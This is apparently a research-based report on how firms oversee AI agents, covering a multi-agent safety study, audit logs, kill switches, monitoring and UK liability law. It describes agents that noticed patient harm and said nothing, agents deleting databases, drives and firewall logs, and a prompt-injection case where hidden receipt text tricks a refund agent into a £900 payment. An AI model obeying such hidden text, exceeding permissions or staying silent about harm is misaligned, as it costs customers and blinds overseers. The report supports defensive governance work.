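(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. Every agent in a team used the same model, and the researchers tested most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

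A second task was to write a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles, with as little misinformation and as many views as possible. These aims also conflicted, because most of the popular articles were misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents, and how many they gained from the most reliable remedy, a safety lead combined with a written safety document.

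| Claude model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | Sepsis: gain from remedy | News: team's shortfall | News: gain from remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 84 | 3 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 29 | 17 | 15 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 19 | 14 | 12 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent's program. The same model had the smallest shortfall on the news task, so a team that does well on one task may do badly on another. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

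To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the first two tasks. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams tended to do these things less often than single agents. On average, a team noticed harm in only 27% of its runs. Some agents that noticed treated the problem as someone else's job, or said nothing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have long studied it in bystanders, who are slower to help when others are present.

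Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the average sepsis gap between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to 4. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but doesn't prove it. They randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but only observed, and didn't control, whether the agents ran tests and fixed problems. On the news task, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

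Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The remedy in the table made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This eliminated the shortfall on the sepsis task with every model except Opus 4.7. On the news task with Opus 4.6, it eliminated only about a third of the shortfall.

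The cause here is partly management and partly the model. Whoever divides up the work can forget to make anyone responsible for the result. But the agents had also seen both goals, and a coding agent that sees its team's program send sepsis patients home and doesn't report it is showing poor judgement. The study covers only Anthropic's models, on tasks where the agents could not fully meet both goals. A firm's agents can normally satisfy both its refund policy and its spending limits, so they would have less reason to sacrifice one for the other.

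### Why the cases can't give a rate

A failure rate depends on both the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. In a search of its own records, Anthropic first found three unauthorised intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four such incidents in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the second search included a lot of work where an intrusion was never likely. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for British companies, because nobody knows how many tasks their agents carry out.

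The count of failures is also unreliable. Crane, Tassos M and Yue all published their own stories, but a large company may keep quiet to protect its legal position, its customer relationships and its share price. Dramatic failures also spread more widely than minor ones, such as an £80 refund on a late toaster.

Some of the public records are unreliable too. In July 2026 a user complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped an entire C: drive, but that case rests on the user's word. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-written summary that states the loss of all the backups as fact. OECD's entry on the BMW dealer, also AI-generated, lists the customer as harmed even though the dealer honoured the price.

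The gap between the survey and the public record is widest in the UK. If the 53% held for even 1,000 large UK companies, about 530 would have had a violation that affected the business or its customers, but no such violation appears to have a detailed public account. Perhaps most were too minor to report, the companies kept them quiet, or the survey overstated their number.

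## How can a firm notice, reconstruct and stop what an agent does?

A firm can reconstruct an agent's decision only if it has kept the text the agent was working from, and ordinary system logs rarely include that text. Limiting the damage is easier, because a cap on payments or an off switch works whether or not anyone understands the decision. Surveys suggest that firms with more of these controls have fewer incidents, but nobody has shown that the controls are the reason.

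### What an audit trail has to contain

Suppose the invented retailer wrote its £100 limit only into the refund agent's instructions, so the forged receipt earned the fraudster £900. About half of the UK CIOs told Dataiku that they could produce an audit trail. For this payment, a complete one would contain:

- the agent's identity, including the versions of its model and instructions, and the name of the person who owns it
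- the instructions in force at the time, and the customer's request
- the data the agent read, including the receipt's hidden line about a supervisor's approval
- the action it requested, a refund of £900
- the permission it used, meaning the account and the setting that let the payment through
- any approval by a person, which in this case is none
- the result, a completed payment.

Someone discovers the fraud by comparing the hidden line with the missing approval. Most business software records only the action, the account and the result. Engineers designed these logs for programs that follow fixed rules. If such a program refunds £64, a programmer can find the reason in the code, but an agent's refund may depend on text it received only once.

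Ordinary logs also use the account to show that an action was authorised. That works when the account belongs to a supervisor who may approve up to £1,000. But the refund agent uses the same account for every payment, so the account doesn't show whether the agent was following the returns policy or a fraudster's instructions.

The retailer would probably have several partial records of the £900 payment.

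| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system's log | The refund agent's account paid £900 to this customer | Why, and on whose authority |
| Order system's access log | The agent opened the order before paying | Whether the order affected its decision |
| Customer's file | The customer sent a letter and a receipt | Whether the agent read the line in white type, which a person opening the receipt wouldn't see |
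| Staff approval queue | No supervisor approved the payment | Whether the agent had grounds to think one had |
| Log of the agent's run | All the text the model received and every action it requested | Why the model put the hidden line above the £100 rule |

Even the last record doesn't fully explain the decision. Asking the agent wouldn't reliably explain it either, for the same reason as in the PocketOS case. A better test is to replay the case 20 times with the hidden line and 20 times without it. If the agent pays £900 in 17 of the replays with the line and in none without it, the line almost certainly caused the payment. But the replay needs the same model version, and 74% of the organisations in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) couldn't log which version had produced a given output.

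Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data securely, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, about half of them in the EU and UK. Half said their organisations could not produce a complete record of an AI system's data access within one business day, and 10% said they could not produce one at all. 17% could do it within an hour. A CIO in any group except the 10% might still have told Dataiku that an audit trail was available.

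Reconstructing what happened is harder when several agents work on one case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents have planned it, retrieved the data and carried it out, each leaving its own partial log. They recommend a single log of everything the agents pass to one another. A shared case number on every entry would make the records much easier to piece together.

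The agent must also be unable to change the record. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise keeping agents where they cannot write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead.

A refund agent's logs cost little to store. If the text of each case came to half a megabyte, a year's cases would take up about 26 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The agencies warn that logs from larger systems can be huge and repetitive, which makes the useful lines hard to find. Full logs also contain customers' letters and receipts, so the retailer has more personal data to protect.

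### Why detection can take days

Customer complaints are the easiest way for a firm to notice an agent's mistakes, but a customer who receives £80 too much probably won't complain. Overpayments may therefore stay hidden until someone checks the accounts or a sample of cases.

Random sampling can take days to find a bad decision. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds break policy and an employee checks ten random cases a day. The chance of finding at least one bad refund each day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, so the first discovery would take ten or eleven days on average. To have an even chance of finding one within a day, the retailer would need to check about 69 of its 140 daily cases. A CIO at such a firm could truthfully give the same answer as the 68% who expected to need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent.

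IBM's survey of 2,000 technology executives seems more encouraging, but it covers only incidents that someone noticed. IBM counted unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct, which leaves out, for example, an overpayment that nobody has found. The executives' organisations had an average of 54 such incidents in a year, and only 17% of them, or about nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain.

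### A register of agents with named owners

A firm has to know which agents exist before it can control them. A useful register of agents lists each one's purpose, the systems it can reach, its owner, and who can switch it off. For the refund agent, the owner might be the head of customer service, with a deputy covering weekends.

The register alone wouldn't reveal the branch manager's voucher agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or digital key that isn't on it. The retailer's mailing system would then reject the voucher agent until somebody registered it. This fails if the manager runs the agent through a personal login, because the mailing system couldn't distinguish the agent's emails from an employee's.

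In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 senior security executives, 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisations. Another 20% left the management of agents to whichever team had deployed them. (Okta sells software for managing digital identities, including those of agents.)

Registering agents costs little but can take a long time. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews by Amazon's cloud division with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects, and teams facing a month's wait for approval of a two-week experiment sometimes stopped asking. A strict register can therefore lead to more hidden agents. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers covered by Pogorelec, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that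 group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to work better.

Registers also go out of date when owners change jobs. Listing an owner who has left is worse than leaving the entry blank, because everyone else assumes someone is watching. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar problem among agents, and naming a safety lead was part of the remedy.

### Narrow permissions

The retailer's next step is to move the £100 limit from the agent's instructions into the payment system. Amazon gives the same advice, based on the interviews with executives, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warned firms in August not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommended giving each agent its own identity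 and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly.

A limit per payment would stop the forged receipt, but the coat in three instalments requires a limit per order. The retailer should also cap the total, because the most it can lose before anyone intervenes is

payments per hour × limit per payment × hours until someone stops the agent.

A faulty agent that handles about six cases an hour, with a £100 limit on each payment, could pay out roughly £14,000 in 24 hours. This assumes it keeps to its usual pace, which it may not, so the payment system should also limit the number of payments.

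Narrow permissions take engineering time to set up, and they tend to widen. When an agent fails for lack of access, someone has to decide whether to grant more, and the quickest fix is to grant broad access. Nobody has the same immediate reason to take access away. Among Okta's respondents, 21% said their organisations used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions for agents. If several agents share an account, the firm can't tell from the payment log which of them paid the £900.

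None of these limits would stop the £80 refund on the late toaster.

### Approval by a person

Some actions should need a person's approval because they are expensive or hard to undo. At the retailer, these might include refunds above £100, changes to a customer's bank details, and any email to more than 50 people, which would have caught the two hundred misdirected vouchers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, not the agent. If the agent decided, someone could persuade it that an unusual refund didn't need approval.

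Approving every action takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes per case, checking all 1,000 weekly refunds would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job. If 80 of them were above £100, checking only those would take four hours.

Supervisors typically fail by approving actions out of habit. A supervisor who has approved 99 sound refunds in a row will look less carefully at the next one. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Doctors respond similarly to software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings, although many of the overrides were justified.

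Agents probably make this worse, since they write fluent summaries. If the supervisor sees only "£900 refund, previously approved", the forged receipt has deceived two reviewers instead of one. The approval screen should show the original order and receipt, along with the text the software extracted from them. The retailer could also add known bad cases to the queue and count how many the supervisor approves. In the survey covered by Pogorelec, 45% of decision-makers believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, so a rule requiring a human check doesn't guarantee that one happens.

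Some firms appear to have become more cautious about letting agents act without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat that asked whether agents could change live software or systems based on automated tests alone. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that their organisation already allowed this for some changes or was working to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, with 32% allowing it and 24% working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

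A drop that large in one month is suspicious. The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers drawn from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and only about 118 of the 140 people in August worked at organisations with autonomous agents. The August group also had more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%, so their greater number can't explain the whole drop. The surveys don't establish a cause, and they cover software changes rather than decisions such as refunds.

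### Monitoring against stated rules

VentureBeat's August survey also suggests that testing before launch isn't enough. Of the respondents whose organisations tested their AI before deployment, 61% had seen an agent or another language-model feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that reached customers within the past year.

Much of the necessary monitoring needs no AI. A short program could compare every refund with the retailer's rules soon after payment:

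- It could recalculate the return period from the purchase date in the order system, which would catch the late toaster.
- It could add up all refunds on the same order, which would catch the coat.
- It could look for payments above £100 without a matching entry in the approval queue, which would catch the forged receipt.

These checks would cut detection time from days to minutes, but only for rules that are written precisely. For vaguer rules, such as "Treat customers fairly", a firm can have a second AI model read the cases, as the security agencies suggest. Hidden text that fools the first model may also fool the second, especially if the second is a copy of the first.

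False alarms are the main ongoing burden of monitoring. Suppose a monitor catches nine in ten bad refunds and wrongly flags one in twenty good ones. If 10 of the week's 1,000 refunds are bad, it will raise about 58 alerts, of which nine are real. Staff who find nothing wrong five times out of six will soon skim the alerts, so monitoring fails in the same way as approval.

Kiteworks found that 37% of organisations had immediate alerts for unusual data access by AI, while 25% had no formal process for detecting it.

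### A tested way to suspend an agent

To stop an agent, the retailer has to prevent it from taking new cases, cancel its access to the payment system, hold any payments still in the queue and give its open cases to staff. It must also stop any other agents the agent has started. In its August advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, the NCSC says that firms should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model.

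Published estimates of how many firms can't do this range from 5% to 79%.

| Source | Who answered | What they lacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, June 2026 | 306 security executives | Any ability to identify or stop a rogue agent | 5% |
| IDC, September 2026 | Security leaders | The ability to shut down a rogue agent once deployed | 35% |
| Kiteworks, December 2025 | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | The ability to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly | 60% |
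| Kiteworks, July 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | A kill switch | 70% or 79% |

The 35% comes from *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), an article by marketing staff at the market research firm IDC. The article doesn't describe the survey behind the figure. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* gives 60% as the share that can't terminate a misbehaving agent, but the company's *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings* adds the word "quickly". The July report puts the share with a kill switch at 30% in one place and 21% in another.

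The word "quickly" explains much of the range. A kill switch is a dedicated control that ends an agent's activity at once. A firm without one can still delete the agent's account or disconnect a server, as Summer Yue switched off the computer to save an inbox. Only 26% of Okta's respondents could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and the 74% who couldn't are in line with Kiteworks' July figures. So most large organisations can probably stop an agent eventually, but not within minutes.

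In Kiteworks' December report, 40% of firms had a kill switch, so Kiteworks concluded that firms had since gone backwards. But over the same period, the share with human review fell from 59% to 30%, and the share with monitoring fell from 58% to 31%. It is unlikely that about half the firms with human review dropped it in about six months. The second survey more likely covered different organisations or used different questions.

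Stopping the refund agent creates a backlog of 140 cases a day, which staff may no longer have the time or training to handle. A manager therefore has a reason to hesitate while the evidence is still unclear. Rehearsing the shutdown shows how long it takes and which other systems break, and lets staff practise the manual process. According to Kiteworks, 23% of organisations with AI in live use had never tested whether they could terminate an agent.

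### Recovery

After the agent has stopped, the retailer still has to find every affected case. If the trail includes the text of each receipt, staff can search for other documents with the same hidden line. If it records only payments, they must reopen months of refunds by hand. A common mistake is to correct only the case that somebody complained about.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others. The retailer can restore a deleted record from a backup if the agent's account couldn't reach the backup too. It can ask a customer to return £80, though collecting it may cost more than that. It can't recall an email sent to the wrong mailing list. Spending on recovery therefore can't replace prior approval for irreversible actions.

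The agent needs restoring as well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions, so that a firm can return to one that behaved well. This helps if a new instruction or model caused the problem, but not with the forged receipt, which the old version would probably accept too.

### Do firms with more controls have fewer incidents?

IBM reported that organisations with controls built into their AI systems ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance, but had 25% fewer incidents. Together, these figures imply an implausibly large effect. If a firm with manual governance had 100 agents and 54 incidents, a firm with built-in controls would have 1,600 agents and about 40 incidents, or roughly one-twentieth as many per agent.

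No set of controls is likely to be that good. The organisations with built-in controls may use their agents for simpler work, or count small automated steps as agents. IBM also counts an incident only if a person had to correct it, which favours these organisations. If a payment system automatically rejects an agent's £900 refund, nobody has to correct anything, so the event isn't counted. The control has helped, but the agent behaves no better. IBM's comparison shows only a correlation, and the company sells AI governance software.

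Kiteworks reports a much larger difference. Of the organisations with at most two of its eleven security controls, 91% had an AI incident in the past year, compared with 34% of those with nine or more. Only 32 organisations had nine or more, so that group's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 50%, which is still far below 91%. Firms that monitor closely ought to notice more incidents, which makes the result more persuasive. But well-run firms may have both more controls and fewer incidents for other reasons, such as better staff.

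The UK results don't fit easily with the idea that controls prevent trouble. In Okta's survey, which had about 100 UK respondents, 36% of UK organisations rated their governance of AI identities as advanced, the highest share of the six countries. Yet in Dataiku's survey, the UK's rate of reported violations was well above average. Good controls may bring more violations to light, or UK executives may rate their own controls too generously.

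### Deciding whether an agent should run

According to The News International, Dataiku's chief executive, Douetteau, said most companies can observe an agent but can't decide whether it should keep running. Dataiku sells a product for both, so advice from a body that sells no such product is a useful comparison.

The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a blog post reprinted by the website New Business, largely supports Douetteau. The NCSC asks firms to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It adds that the people responsible need both the power and the incentive to intervene. A monitoring dashboard can't give them either. For example, if switching off the refund agent would make the head of customer service miss a target, the agent will probably stay on.

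Douetteau was talking about agents already at work, whereas the NCSC wants firms to assign these jobs before they connect an agent to real systems or data. It also tells them to consider whether they need AI at all, since simplifying or removing a process may be safer. If a firm can't understand, monitor or contain what an agent does, the NCSC considers the agent not ready for deployment. A retailer with three agents could record these decisions on a single page, but one with three hundred would probably need software to track them.

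The evidence is mixed for Douetteau's claim that firms are better at watching AI than stopping it. Kiteworks' December report supports the claim, with 58% of firms monitoring their AI and 40% having a kill switch. In July the figures were 31% and either 21% or 30%, so the gap had narrowed from 18 points to either 10 or 1.

In joint guidance, the NCSC and its foreign partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than anything Douetteau proposed. Read strictly, this rules out an agent that pays refunds and reads customers' letters, though a looser reading would let the agent settle small refunds under a firm cap and leave the rest to staff. Either way, most large UK companies have probably gone further than the guidance advises, since nearly all the UK CIOs in Dataiku's earlier survey had agents in critical work.

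## Who answers for the harm when an agent fails a customer in the UK?

The firm that deployed the agent nearly always answers for the harm. An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue, fine or prosecute it, and responsibility must fall on a person or a company. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English court has yet ruled on whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, so parts of the answer are still lawyers' predictions.

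### Contract and negligence

The most detailed predictions come from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Its July 2026 legal statement covers unintended harm from AI. The statement doesn't cover Scotland or Northern Ireland, and it doesn't bind the courts, though they have cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

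An employer is automatically liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work, a rule called vicarious liability. The Taskforce concluded that the rule doesn't extend to AI, because an AI tool is not a person. A customer who sues in negligence must therefore show that people were careless, for example in how they designed, tested or deployed the agent. A retailer would be in a weak position if it launched its refund agent without testing it on late returns, but might not be liable if it had tested the agent on thousands of them.

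English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant. For a customer who has lost £80, a contract claim is usually simpler.

### When the agent promises too much

Suppose the refund agent tells the customer returning the toaster late that the return window is still open, and promises £80 if the customer posts it back. The customer spends £6 on postage. Staff then notice that the window has closed and refuse the refund.

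The customer can sue the retailer for breach of contract. In English law, a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return, and posting the toaster at the agent's request probably counts. (In Scotland, a business's promise can bind without anything in return.) It probably doesn't matter that no human made the promise. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal accepted that a car park could make a contract with a driver through an automatic ticket machine. But a ticket machine offers only the terms its owner chose, while the refund agent made up its own. The Taskforce did not examine how AI forms contracts, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

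The retailer's best defence would be that the promise was a mistake and the customer knew it. A customer has reason to suspect a mistake if offered £8,000 for an £80 toaster, but not if offered £80. A fraudster who used hidden text to obtain the promise certainly has reason to suspect one.

If the contract claim fails, the customer can argue that the retailer carelessly made a false statement. The Taskforce's view, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, is that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as the business's own. But this claim is worth less, because damages would aim to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. The damages would cover the toaster and the £6 postage, but not the promised £80.

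The retailer might display a warning that its agent can make errors. The Taskforce thinks someone who merely passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. That seems unlikely to protect a retailer that uses the agent to settle refunds, since customers have to rely on its answers.

The customer's claim is against the retailer, not the company that supplied the agent. A claim for £80 would go through the small claims procedure. The retailer doesn't have to report the broken promise to any regulator.

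### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false promise is Canadian. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused.

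British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found in Moffatt's favour in February 2024. It reasoned that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. According to Pinsent Masons, the tribunal concluded that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the other page.

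The decision isn't binding in the UK because it comes from another country, and small-claims tribunal decisions don't set precedent even in British Columbia. A UK judge could still find the reasoning persuasive. The Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about website chatbots under English law.

No comparable UK decision appears to have followed. The nearest is *Ayinde* (June 2025), in which lawyers had cited cases that didn't exist. The High Court held that lawyers remain responsible for checking legal research done with AI. The case concerned lawyers' duties to the court, so it is little guide to what a retailer owes its customers.

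### Consumer law

A private claim over £80 is rarely worth a customer's time, so a regulator may matter more. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to decide, without first going to court, that a firm has broken consumer law. The authority can fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may order it to compensate customers.

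The CMA's March 2026 guidance makes a firm responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. This is consistent with the Taskforce's position on vicarious liability, because consumer law places duties directly on the business that deals with the customer, regardless of who committed the wrong. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding, but the legislation behind it is.

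An agent can break consumer law while following its firm's policy. If the returns policy excludes sale items, for example, the agent might refuse to refund a cracked kettle bought in a sale. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer normally has 30 days to reject faulty goods, whatever the policy.

In its guidance, the Competition and Markets Authority expects firms to correct an agent quickly once they discover a problem, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The guidance doesn't require firms to notify the regulator.

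### When the agent sends data to the wrong customer

Now suppose the refund agent replies to the customer with the coat and attaches a letter from the customer with the kettle. The letter contains a home address and bank details.

The kettle customer can claim compensation from the retailer, which data protection law calls the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that runs the agent on the retailer's instructions is normally a "processor" and is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored those instructions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, but it lists the division of roles along an agent's supply chain as a new difficulty.

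The Court of Appeal's decision in *Farley v Paymaster* (August 2025) helps the customer. Hundreds of police officers had brought claims after their pension statements were sent to old addresses. The court held that they didn't have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes or show that their claims reached a minimum level of seriousness, but they did need well-founded reasons to fear misuse of their data. The kettle customer would be in a stronger position because a stranger has certainly received the bank details, though compensation for a single email would probably be small.

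The customer can also complain to the retailer directly. Since 19 June 2026, firms have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, according to Mishcon de Reya.

Sending data to the wrong person is a personal data breach even if it was an accident. Under the rules set out in the ICO's *Personal data breaches*, the retailer has up to three duties:

- It must record the breach, however minor.
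- It must notify the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
- It must tell the kettle customer without undue delay if the risk is high.

The retailer should probably notify the ICO because the customer's bank details are in a stranger's inbox. It may also have to tell the customer, depending on how likely fraud is, but telling them would be sensible either way so they can watch their account. A retailer that fails to notify the ICO when required can be fined up to £8.7 million or 2% of global turnover.

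### When the 72 hours start

The time limit for reporting a breach runs from when the firm becomes aware of it, not from when the agent makes the error. A firm is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

Suppose the agent sends the letter at 10:00 on a Monday, and nobody notices until 14:00 on Friday, when the coat customer forwards it to the complaints team. The retailer now has clear evidence of the error, 100 hours after it happened. It has until 14:00 the next Monday to notify the ICO, because weekends count. It can report what it knows by then and send the rest later.

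A firm could take a month to detect a leak and still report it on time, so the 68% of UK CIOs who expected to need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent were not predicting that they would miss this deadline. But slow detection may show that a firm breached its separate duty to have appropriate security, and in the meantime the kettle customer doesn't know to watch for fraud.

If the first sign of a breach is only a vague complaint, the firm may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period starts, but it can't delay that investigation. A supplier that discovers the breach first must tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer's 72 hours start when it is told.

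The retailer's position is less certain if the coat customer's complaint goes to the refund agent, which apologises and closes the case. The retailer has received clear evidence, but no person there has read it. A regulator would probably be unsympathetic to a firm that let an agent handle complaints about the agent's own conduct, though no ruling appears to settle whether such a firm counts as "aware".

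### Banks and other financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of banks, insurers and other financial firms, said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, mainly the Consumer Duty, which has required firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty still applies when a bank buys its agent from another company. The FCA can also hold a senior manager personally accountable for failings in their area.

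Customers cannot sue a bank simply for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can make a complaint, which is easier than going to court. If a bank's agent promises to refund an £80 fee and the bank refuses, the customer can complain to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to respond. The customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so the customer might win even if a contract claim would fail. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank must comply.

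Financial firms must also tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and must do so immediately if a problem could seriously harm customers. Thousands of wrongly rejected insurance claims would probably require immediate notice, but one mistaken promise wouldn't.

How the rules apply to agents is still under discussion. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), policymakers are increasingly focused on how existing frameworks will work when AI makes decisions instead of assisting with them.

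### How the retailer and its supplier divide the loss

Once the retailer has paid its customers, it may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The amount it recovers will usually depend on its contract with that company, as Shoosmiths and other law firms emphasise.

Suppose a faulty update from the supplier makes the agent promise £80 each to 300 customers, and the retailer has to pay the full £24,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of £10,000, the retailer bears at least £14,000. A court can disregard an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but businesses can't count on that. If the fault lay in the retailer's own instructions to the agent, the retailer may recover nothing.

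The retailer may have no contract with the developer of the underlying model, in which case it would need to claim in negligence. Enyo Law reports the Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI, or the developer of a narrow application, is more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model that someone used in an unforeseeable way.

Liability also depends on what caused the error. Developers and deployers can be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. They are generally not liable when an outsider misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. Prompt injection is hard to classify because an outsider causes it, but the risk is well known in the industry. A retailer that let an agent with access to every customer's data read receipts would struggle to argue that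 a resulting leak was unforeseeable.

The Competition and Markets Authority advises firms to discuss consumer law with suppliers before buying an agent. That is also the time to agree who pays for errors and who keeps the logs, since a retailer without logs may be unable to prove that its supplier was at fault.

### Where the law is unsettled

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses possible "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm but no person or company is liable. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, made no proposals in that paper and stressed that a gap isn't necessarily wrong. People already suffer some losses that nobody has to compensate.

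Foreseeability is one difficulty. A firm is normally liable in negligence only for harm of a foreseeable kind, but everyone knows that agents sometimes behave unpredictably. If this makes every kind of harm foreseeable, the test no longer limits liability. If it doesn't, a firm might escape liability by arguing that the agent's behaviour was too strange to foresee. The Law Commission notes that a defendant who took all reasonable precautions may avoid liability even if the harm was foreseeable, which suggests that disputes will often depend on how well the firm tested and supervised the agent.

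Some offences also depend on what a person knew. In the Law Commission's example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements sell more. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but no employee has read the messages. The company might therefore commit no offence, even though investors lost money because of the messages.

The Law Commission also raised the radical option of giving AI systems legal personality. This would do little for the toaster customer unless the agent also had money or insurance, which the retailer already has.

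A more practical reform is under consultation until 14 January 2027. Currently, people can claim for death, injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product without proving fault, but software on its own generally isn't a product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to include AI systems supplied digitally. It would also allow compensation for destroyed data and let courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. A UK photographer who lost files as Tassos M did might then have a claim against the developer. The changes wouldn't help in the case of the late toaster, because breaking a promise of £80 doesn't damage property or data. The final report is due in late 2027, and any change would need legislation after that.

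*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has sections on uncertain legal liability and the lack of effective remedies. The report's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both AI developers and the firms that deploy their systems, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

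### Should firms have to report agent incidents?

No general UK rule appears to require a firm to report an incident just because it involved an AI agent. Existing reporting duties depend on the type of harm or firm.

| Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Any controller of personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The ICO, within 72 hours of awareness |
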